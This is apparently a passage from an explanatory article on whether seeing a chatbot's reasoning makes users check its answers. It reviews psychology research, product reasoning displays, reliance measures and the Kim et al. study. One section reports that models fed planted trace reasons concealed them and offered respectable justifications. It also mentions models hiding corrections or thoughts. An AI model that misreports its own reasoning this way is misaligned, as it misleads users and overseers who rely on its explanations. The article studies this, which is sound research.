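# Does Seeing a Language Model's Reasoning Make People Think Harder?

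## Two kinds of thinking and what users see of a model's reasoning

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many products show users those steps, or a summary of them, next to the answer. Seeing the steps might lead people to examine the answer more closely, or it might reassure them so that they examine it less. Researchers who study this often borrow terms from dual-process theory, a family of ideas in psychology about how people reason.

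### Fast and slow thinking

According to dual-process theory, people think about problems in two ways. Intuitive thinking, or System 1, is fast, takes little effort, and relies on cues such as how familiar or fluent something feels. Deliberate thinking, or System 2, is slow and takes effort, but it can check and override a first impression. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction as "fast" and "slow" thinking.

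A puzzle in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) illustrates the difference. The lilies in a lake double every day and cover the whole lake after 10 days. How long do they take to cover half of it? Many people immediately think of 5, because half of 10 is 5. The right answer is 9, because the lilies double between day 9 and day 10. On day 5 they still have five doublings to go, so they cover only 1/32 of the lake, or about 3 per cent.

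Anyone who checks the answer 5 can see in a few seconds that it is wrong, since a lake half covered on day 5 would be full on day 6. People get the problem wrong because 5 comes to mind so readily that they never check it. According to Reese, fewer than 40 per cent of the people who tried problems of this type solved them. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how able or inclined a person is to reflect on a question instead of giving the first answer that comes to mind.

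Psychologists dispute whether these are two systems or two ends of a continuum. Evans and Stanovich (2013) quote several critics of the theory, including Magda Osman, who held that a single system could explain the same evidence. The psychologist Wim De Neys argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that after at least 30 years of debate no good evidence exists to settle the matter, and that psychologists should move on. The dispute matters little for the study of chatbots, because on either view people sometimes check their first impressions and sometimes don't. Another of his criticisms matters more in practice. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022), he objects to the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce responses that the other does not. If he is right, some people reach 9 by intuition, so a correct answer alone does not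 prove that anyone deliberated. Experimenters therefore look for other signs of effort.

Someone reading a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as someone solving the puzzle. They have a finished-sounding response before they have done any work, and they can accept it or test it.

### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

Developers first got models to write out steps because the steps improved the answers. In an experiment that Reese describes, Michal Kosinski of Stanford and two colleagues gave puzzles like the lily pond to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which solved fewer than 5 per cent of them. When the researchers added a line such as "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", the model worked step by step every time and its accuracy rose to about 30 per cent. Current models work step by step without the hint. Steps that improve a model's answers may not suit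 a human reader.

A model's *reasoning trace* is the full text it produces before its answer. A trace can be long and untidy. *Thinking*, a guide for software developers from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace, written for the user. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that a model writes after the answer is fixed, such as a chatbot's reply when a user asks why it gave a certain answer.

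The same answer can come with any of these three texts. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, prepared all three for a set of exam problems. They took the traces from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that exposes them, had a second model condense those traces into summaries, and had a third write arguments in favour of R1's answers. They note that people often read a trace as a "provenance explanation", a record of where the answer came from. A post-hoc explanation is not such a record, though it may look just as much like one on the screen.

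### What the main products show in late 2026

Palod and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the reasoning trace and offer a summary instead. The companies' own pages largely confirm this.

In the Claude app, a "Thinking" label with a timer appears while the model works, and users can click open a section above the reply to read a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* tells users that reading this summary can be valuable for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, users cannot turn thinking off. According to the developers' guide, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw text. Anthropic omits the summary by default when outside developers call its current models, so a third-party app built on Claude may show no reasoning. The company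 was more open in 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a visible thought process. Anthropic called that display a research preview and worried that models might start hiding some of their thoughts if they learned that the thoughts would be shown.

OpenAI's practice is similar. Its help page for GPT-5.5 said that users who selected the Thinking mode by hand would see a "Thinking trace", but that those whom ChatGPT switched into the mode automatically might not see one if the reasoning was brief. This "trace" is a summary in the sense used here. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to show users a summarised version of the reasoning, as ChatGPT does, with a summariser model that blocks harmful content. Under GPT-6, users pick a thinking level, and a reply may begin while the model is still thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*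 does not specify how much of the reasoning then appears. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers who use the company's models directly receive no raw reasoning and get a summary only if they request one.

Google has the same arrangement for developers. *Gemini thinking* states that Google's models return only the final answer unless the developer switches on "thought summaries", which Google defines as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. Unlike the other companies' developer services, DeepSeek's returns the chain of thought itself, and thinking is on by default, according to its *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also expose complete traces.

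A user of ChatGPT or Claude usually gets a summary, and often has to click to read it. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Too Much?* that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down element, which they left out of their own experiment. A person who never opens it sees little more than a sign that the model has been thinking. Experiments that show everyone the full reasoning therefore expose participants to more of it than most people see in daily use.

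### Steps as something to check

One prediction is that steps give users something to check, so they check. The developers' guide from Anthropic happens to contain a good specimen. To the question of the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model answers 21, and the summary lists three lines of working:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A user who sees only the 21 must redo the problem or trust the answer. If the working is also shown, anyone with a calculator can check each line and easily find a slip. Or suppose a chatbot answered the lily pond puzzle with 5 and gave as its reason that half the lake takes half the time. A reader who would have accepted the 5 on its own may stop at that reason, remember the doubling, and see the mistake. On this view, visible reasoning helps people start thinking deliberately because it makes answers easier to check.

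The prediction holds only if users open the reasoning, follow it and care enough to look for a fault, and if the text contains steps that bear on the answer.

Even a careful reader can miss what drove an answer, because the displayed text may leave it out. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted reasons in the traces of three models, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. One planted line told the model to leave Einstein off a list of the century's greatest scientists because he was human and it hated humans. Without such lines, the models named the expected item in over 99 per cent of their lists. With them, the figure fell to 26 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and about 8 per cent for each Qwen model, which shows that the traces steered the answers. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged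 the planted reason in 5 per cent of cases, the larger Qwen model in 18 per cent and the smaller in 1 per cent. The models instead offered respectable reasons, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. When the planted reasons were milder, acknowledgement rose to between 14 and 71 per cent. The study tested explanations given after the fact, and it used lines that no model would normally write. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work on omissions in the traces themselves, including a 2025 paper by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues in which models corrected their own errors without acknowledging it. A summary can leave out still more, because another model condenses the trace. Such omissions matter little for the greatest common divisor, where the three divisions are right or wrong whatever went on inside the model. They matter more when a chatbot recommends a job candidate or a treatment, because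 the user might have objected to the missing reason.

### Steps as a sign of competence

The rival prediction is that users check an answer less when it comes with reasoning steps, because they take the steps' mere presence, length and fluency as evidence that the answer is sound. This idea goes back at least to the 1980s, when the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion takes one of two routes. They argued that people take the central route, weighing the arguments, only when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the message through. Otherwise people take the peripheral route and respond to simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

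Petty and Cacioppo published an experiment in 1984 that comes close to the question of long and short reasoning. Students read three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for compulsory final-year examinations. Some students believed that the plan might affect them, and their opinions depended on how good the arguments were. The others, who had no stake in it, agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even if all nine were weak.

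Shelly Chaiken described the shortcuts as rules people learn from experience, such as that length implies strength or that experts are usually right. These rules are reasonable because they often work. In her 1980 experiment, students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments in the message, while the others responded to how likeable its author seemed. Length influenced the more engaged readers in her study but the less engaged ones in Petty and Cacioppo's, so an effect of length does not by itself show that a reader was careless. Both experiments dealt with opinions on campus policy, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to chatbot answers, which are often plainly right or wrong.

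An explanation can sway people even when it contains no information. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed, about as many as for a real reason. When the favour was larger, with twenty pages to copy, the empty reason did no better than no reason, and only a real one helped. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues as evidence that such "placebic" explanations can also influence people's trust in computer systems.

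Some real reasoning summaries come close to this. OpenAI's guide for developers gives a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary describes the question as straightforward, mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with a decision to give a clear and direct answer. It contains no evidence that the capital is Paris, so if a user were more confident after reading it, the content would not be the reason.

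Fluency may have an effect of its own. Psychologists call the ease with which people take something in *processing fluency*, and people tend to mistake that ease for a sign that something is true or that they understand it. Fernandes and colleagues cite research by Matthew Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer in which fluent explanations made readers feel that they understood more when their comprehension had not improved. A raw trace is long but often hard to read, while a summary is short and smooth, so a user who relies on cues might be impressed by the length of the trace or the fluency of the summary.

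A messy trace may not make people think harder just because it is difficult to read. In a well-known 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues, students solved more cognitive reflection problems when the questions appeared in a hard-to-read font. But in 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved.

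Both predictions can be true, for different users or for the same user at different times. Based on Petty and Cacioppo's account, we would expect people who know the subject and have something at stake to check the reasoning, and others to accept it. Fernandes and colleagues registered a mixture of the two predictions before their experiment, expecting visible reasoning to raise trust and improve performance.

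The predictions differ in how users treat wrong answers. A user who sees ten right answers and ten wrong ones without any reasoning might accept six of each. If seeing the steps leads to checking, the same user might accept eight of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. If the steps serve as a cue to competence, the user might accept eight of each. Acceptance of right answers rises by the same amount in both cases, so an experiment that includes only right answers, or measures only how much people say they trust the system, can't show whether users are checking the steps or just trusting them.

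## How studies measure whether a user deliberates

Researchers can't observe deliberation directly, so they infer it from three kinds of evidence. Process measures record what a user does while reaching an answer, such as how long they take or whether they open a source. Outcome measures record whether the user accepted the AI's answer or found its mistake. Self-reports are the user's ratings of trust, confidence or helpfulness.

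In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight difficult factual questions with the help of prewritten chatbot responses. The researchers logged time, clicks on sources and whether participants wrote a follow-up question. They also recorded whether each participant's answer was right and whether it matched the chatbot's. Finally, they asked participants how confident they were and how well the chatbot's response justified its answer.

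### Time, clicks and thinking aloud

Time is the easiest process measure to collect. Someone who accepts a long argument after three seconds can hardly have checked it. Slow responses are harder to interpret, because an answer with reasoning takes longer to read. Kim and colleagues asked for explanations of at most 180 words. At 240 words a minute, just reading 180 words takes 45 seconds. Raw traces can be far longer. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that averaged over 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, on mathematical questions. It is better to compare the time users spend on right and wrong answers with equally long reasoning. If they spend longer on the wrong ones, they have probably noticed a problem.

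A click on a source is a more direct sign of checking, though people can also check an answer against what they already know. Follow-up questions are ambiguous. Kim and colleagues treat them partly as a sign of dissatisfaction with the response, but note that a satisfying answer can also make people curious.

Some researchers ask participants how mentally demanding a task was. Felder and colleagues had 18 people read reasoning traces either as raw text or as interactive diagrams. People understood the model's reasoning better and reported less effort with the diagrams. A high rating of mental demand may therefore mean only that the text was hard to follow.

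Asking people to think aloud reveals much more about how they deliberate than their final answers do. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded 16 people talking through their work with ChatGPT. On a question about grains of rice that double on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant at first judged its answer correct, then checked the sources and saw the mistake. The final answer alone would have shown that this person was right, but not that they had nearly accepted the error or what changed their mind. However, sixteen people are too few to show how common such checks are, and having to talk may make people more careful than usual.

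Those participants were reading ordinary ChatGPT replies. Similar studies of people reading a model's reasoning trace are scarce. The closest is probably *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), in which participants described how they look for errors in traces. Some first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable. Others checked the key assumptions, and one looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. Several found the traces too long, and several could not connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself. The four experts Felder and colleagues interviewed preferred to read summaries first and then open only some of the details. All these people had been asked to examine reasoning, so their accounts don't show how often ordinary users examine it unprompted.

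Eye-tracking studies of people reading model reasoning are even harder to find. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) shows what the method can record, though its participants were reading a text with an AI assistant, not inspecting a model's reasoning. In one sample analysis, a reader looked six times at the heading and first sentence of a passage on quantum physics, and went back to earlier terms after about 47 seconds. Similar data for a reasoning summary would show whether users look at it, but not why they reread a line, since both confused and careful readers do that.

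### What people say about themselves

Ratings are easy to collect and show how a display makes people feel, but they are weaker evidence of what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Reported reliance tended to be higher among people who used the AI's explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more.

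Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. In the thinking-aloud sessions, people who ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from ChatGPT rated their confidence at 6.15 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.97 for those who agreed with a right one. The first average comes from only nine cases, but it shows why researchers use calibration scores, which compare confidence with accuracy.

Researchers also ask people to rate the reasoning itself. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants read some facts, a question, a model's answer and its reasoning, then rated statements about the reasoning on a five-point scale. People could give such ratings after reading the text closely or only glancing at it. A favourable rating also doesn't necessarily mean that the text helped. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants judged the AI's answer correctly 56 per cent of the time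 when they called a reasoning trace helpful, compared with 67 per cent when they called it unhelpful.

### Why agreement is ambiguous

The simplest outcome measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a user's decisions that match the AI's. It does not distinguish users who checked the AI's reasoning from users who were merely reassured by it. It can also be high when users did not rely on the AI at all, because they would have given the same answers alone.

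Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out signals from noise. It separately measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must catch an AI system's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyse how people take advice from AI.

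The idea is that each answer gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but there is overlap, and the user accepts whatever looks sound enough. Let H be the share of right answers the user accepts and F the share of wrong answers the user accepts. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the user's average impression of right answers and their average impression of wrong ones. When it is zero, the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion is how convincing an answer must seem before the user accepts it. It is negative when the user accepts answers readily and positive when the user tends to reject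 them. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out.

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Ana accepts 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 65 and 55. Both accept 120 of the 200 answers, so their agreement is the same. But Ana's sensitivity is z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09, and Ben's is 0.26.

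| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 40 | 60% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Ben | 65 | 55 | 60% | 55% | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Ben, reassured by reasoning | 80 | 72 | 76% | 54% | 0.26 | −0.71 |

The last row shows what might happen if Ben saw the model's reasoning and took it as a sign of competence. His agreement would rise by 16 points, his sensitivity would stay the same, and he would judge slightly fewer answers correctly. If Ben instead used the reasoning to check the answers and began judging them as Ana does, his agreement would not change. A researcher who measured only agreement would find a large effect in the first case and none in the second.

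Sensitivity, the ability to tell whether an answer is right, does not measure deliberation itself. A user may spot mistakes by intuition, or may think hard about a physics problem and still fail to judge the answer correctly. The most convincing evidence would be a rise in sensitivity together with a sign of effort, such as opening more sources.

Many experiments give each person only a few answers to judge, so someone may accept all of the right ones. H is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A person who accepts four right answers out of four then scores 4.5/5, or 0.9, instead of 1. The same paper counts a corrected error as a hit, rather than an accepted right answer. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so comparing criteria across studies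 requires knowing which definition each one uses.

### Measures that begin with the user's own answer

Researchers can test whether the AI changed someone's mind by asking for the person's answer before showing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

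Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do. They set aside the cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whom the user relied on. Where exactly one of them is right, four outcomes remain:

| User's first answer | AI's answer | User's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
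| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

From these they calculate two proportions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the user's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and is the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the user's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and is the share in which the user kept their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair the *appropriateness of reliance*. A perfect user would score 1 on both.

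This definition of over-reliance is narrower than the usual one because Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a user and an AI make the same mistake and the user sticks to it. Many researchers count those cases as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the broader approach and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Two experiments could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

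Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. RAIR was 39 per cent with highlights and 30 per cent without. RSR was 69 per cent with highlights and 72 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the highlights reduced under-reliance without making people accept more bad advice.

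They also took the RSR of 72 per cent in the group without highlights as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because the same group kept its own answer in 70 per cent of cases when the AI was right, which suggests that people were reluctant to switch either way. In signal detection terms, for cases of disagreement, H is RAIR and F is 1 − RSR. Calculated from the group averages, sensitivity was about 0.04 without the highlights and 0.23 with them. The highlights may have helped a little, but both groups were poor at telling good advice from bad.

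In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson adapted the measures to language models and added a ratio that makes this kind of problem easier to see:

- Appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR / (1 − RSR)

One measure compares how often people switch to right advice with how often they switch to wrong advice. A value of 1 means that they don't distinguish between the two. For the hotel reviews, the value was 1.05 without the highlights and 1.27 with them.

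Other experiments show why both measures matter. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, but a lower RSR than no explanation. People switched to the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. It warns against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

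People are sometimes too reluctant to take an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means people were cautious about taking the advice and not very good at telling right advice from wrong. In the datasets where some people also saw explanations, the researchers found no clear overall improvement in sensitivity. Those explanations were mostly highlighted words, heatmaps or examples, so the result may not carry over to step-by-step reasoning.

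### How the experiment can change the behaviour it measures

Researchers often measure whether people notice errors by asking them, but the question itself can prompt people to look. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether a model's reasoning contained a factual or logical error before asking whether they agreed with its verdict or trusted it. The researchers treat the answer as a sign of the spontaneous scrutiny a reader might apply when skimming, but chatbot users aren't asked that question. Each participant saw only one piece of reasoning, so at least they couldn't grow more suspicious as the study went on. The researchers also included reasoning without any planted error, and 15.5 per cent of people who saw it reported an error anyway. Without that comparison, a reader might mistake guesses and general suspicion for detection.

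Asking for a first answer has a similar effect. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure, which RAIR and RSR require. It makes people think about the problem before they see the AI's answer, and it gives them a position to defend. Many people, though, turn to a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. The procedure may partly explain the reluctance to switch that Berger and colleagues found, although not all of their datasets used it.

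The AI in these experiments is also wrong unusually often, with Kim and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues, and Palod and colleagues all setting it to be wrong half the time. Palod and colleagues explain that if the AI were nearly perfect, people who accepted everything would do well, and every type of explanation would seem to work. That is a sound reason, but current models get far more than half of such questions right, and a sensible user takes that into account. If Ana kept the same habits with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, she would judge 79 answers in 100 correctly, whereas someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 95 correctly. Accepting answers readily may therefore be reasonable in everyday use, even if it looks careless in the laboratory, at least when a mistake does little harm. People may also check less carefully when errors are rare,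 and an experiment in which half the answers are wrong can't test for that.

Experiments also restrict how people can check a chatbot's answer. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web, and participants who wrote a follow-up question never saw a reply. These restrictions ensured that everyone judged the same material, but they removed two obvious ways to test an answer.

Finally, participants may not care whether they are right. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and researchers acknowledged this as a limitation in half of the 22. Some researchers pay for accuracy. Palod and colleagues offered 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a three-dollar base payment, and Schemmer and colleagues offered 12 cents. Such bonuses give people a reason to read the reasoning, but someone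 deciding whether to take a medicine has a much stronger one. A participant who wants to finish quickly may skip reasoning they would study closely if the answer affected their own life.

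## Factual questions answered with and without explanations

Chatbots usually add supporting details, even when the user asks only for a fact. Kim and colleagues studied whether those details help people catch wrong answers. They used their think-aloud sessions to find which features of a response influenced people, then varied those features in the experiment with 308 other people.

### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

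In June 2024, each of the 16 people used ChatGPT to answer a general factual question, a question about health or law, and a maths problem. The questions included whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. Participants could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 attempts, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those.

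The researchers then asked everyone to go through the same questions again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". People gave the same answer in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. Some said they felt more confident because they had received more information or had seen ChatGPT repeat itself, but neither is strong evidence that an answer is right.

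Explanations, contradictions and sources were the features of the responses that stood out. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. Contradictions made people ask more questions. When ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, one person spent three more rounds of questions checking individual facts and reached the right answer. Over both rounds of the study, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

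### The Brazil question and the design of the experiment

Kim and colleagues ran the main experiment in August 2024, after preregistering their design and analysis plan. Participants were adults in the United States who received $3.75 regardless of how well they did. Each of the eight questions had two possible answers. The chatbot, "Theta", was fictional, and its responses were prewritten. In the instructions, the researchers warned that Theta's responses could be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing.

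One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Some participants saw a one-sentence answer, either "no", which is right, or "yes". Others also saw an explanation. The explanation for "no" gave populations of roughly 213 million for Brazil and about 440 million for the continent, and calculated Brazil's share as about 48 per cent. The explanation for "yes" gave almost the same populations, 213 million and 430 million, but described Brazil's share as "a significant majority". Half of the responses, with or without an explanation, included three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of right or wrong answer, explanation or none, and sources or none, randomly assigned to different questions.

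The researchers produced the explanations by choosing an answer and asking ChatGPT why it was correct. These are therefore post-hoc explanations, which argue for one answer throughout, and not reasoning traces. But nine of the 16 people in the thinking-aloud study thought ChatGPT's replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers, in some cases because the reply was set out in steps. So people might respond to a trace in much the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

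The choice of questions also matters. The researchers wrote 32 questions based on two *Weird But True* books for children and tested them on 50 people, who had no help. They kept 12 that fewer than half of those people got right. Random guessing would get about half right, so people's existing beliefs must have tended to point to the wrong answer. For instance, more humans have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than to the Moon, but many people would guess the opposite.

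### Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the averages that Kim and colleagues report.

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
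| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

For answers without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The criterion fell from −0.61 to −0.86, meaning that people accepted answers more readily. Sensitivity moved slightly closer to zero, but the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The results therefore fit better with people treating explanations as a sign of competence than with people using them to check the answers.

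The increase of 4.6 points could be due to chance, since it is small and each percentage is based on only 308 answers. The evidence is stronger when the responses with sources are included. Kim and colleagues report that, across both kinds of response, explanations lowered participants' accuracy from 26.8 to 20.1 per cent when Theta was wrong, which means that agreement with wrong answers rose from 73.2 to 79.9 per cent. Agreement with right answers rose from 70.3 to 79.1 per cent.

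Sensitivity was negative in the first two rows because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, and they are probably right. Someone who already believed that more people had been to the Moon would agree with Theta's wrong answer without relying on Theta. The researchers didn't ask people for their own answers first, so they couldn't separate these people from those whom Theta misled. The 82.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how many people a wrong explanation misled.

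The bare answer seems to have had more influence than the explanation. In the trial run, people without help got fewer than half of these questions right. When Theta gave only an answer, 67.2 per cent of responses were right if that answer was right, and 21.8 per cent if it was wrong. The trial run used a different and much smaller group, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people followed Theta's answer without seeing an explanation for it.

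Whether explanations improve overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment it was right half the time, and without sources, explanations raised participants' accuracy from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 65 to about 75 per cent. They would get more answers right because they deferred to the AI more, without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

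### Satisfaction and follow-up questions

When responses had no sources, people rated how well they justified their answers higher if they included explanations. The average rating rose from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found the arguments for wrong answers just as good as those for right ones. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

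People also asked fewer follow-up questions when an explanation was present. For right answers without sources, the share of participants who wrote one fell from 71.4 to 28.2 per cent. For wrong answers it fell from 65.3 to 27.6 per cent. Most follow-up questions weren't attempts to check the answer. Kim and colleagues sorted 200 of them and found that 61 per cent asked about related content, such as the best time of year to dive at a sunken city, 28.5 per cent asked for sources or explanations, and only 14.5 per cent expressed doubt or disagreement. An explanation answers some of the questions people would otherwise ask, so the drop may largely show that they had what they wanted, rather than that they scrutinised the answers less. It is more worrying that the drop was almost as large when the explanation supported a wrong answer.

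### Did people spend longer thinking?

Kim and colleagues found no significant main effect of explanations on the time participants spent per question, which should have increased if explanations made people deliberate. With explanations, the average time rose from 1.05 to 1.08 minutes (about two seconds) for right answers without sources, and from 0.89 to 1.05 minutes (about ten seconds) for wrong answers.

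These increases are shorter than the time it takes to read an explanation. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. The explanation makes up about 80 of the 93 words in the right response about Brazil and 73 of the 84 in the wrong one. The rest is the opening answer, which everyone saw. At the average speed, the explanations take about 20 and 18 seconds to read. Even someone reading 300 words a minute would need about 15 seconds.

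Some people probably skimmed or skipped the explanations, but the times don't prove it. They cover everything from when the question appeared until the participant moved on, including choosing an answer, giving ratings and writing any follow-up question. With explanations, 43 fewer people in every 100 wrote a follow-up question about a right answer. If a question took 20 seconds to write, that alone would cut the average time by about nine seconds. People may also have made up their minds faster with an argument in front of them. So they could have read every word and still finished at almost the same time.

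If people had read the explanations in full and spent as long as before on everything else, the average time would have risen by nearly 20 seconds. The experiment was large enough to detect a rise of that size but didn't find one, so people either didn't read everything or spent less time on something else. The times don't support the idea that explanations led to extra thought, but they can't show that people thought less.

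It is fairer to compare right and wrong answers that both had explanations. People spent 1.08 minutes on the right ones and 1.05 on the wrong ones, so on average they didn't slow down when the explanation supported a wrong answer. When Theta gave only an answer, they were about ten seconds faster on the wrong ones, presumably because those answers matched what they already believed, but explanations removed that difference. A few readers may have hesitated over the wrong explanations, but the researchers found no significant interaction to confirm it.

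### Sources helped, though few people opened them

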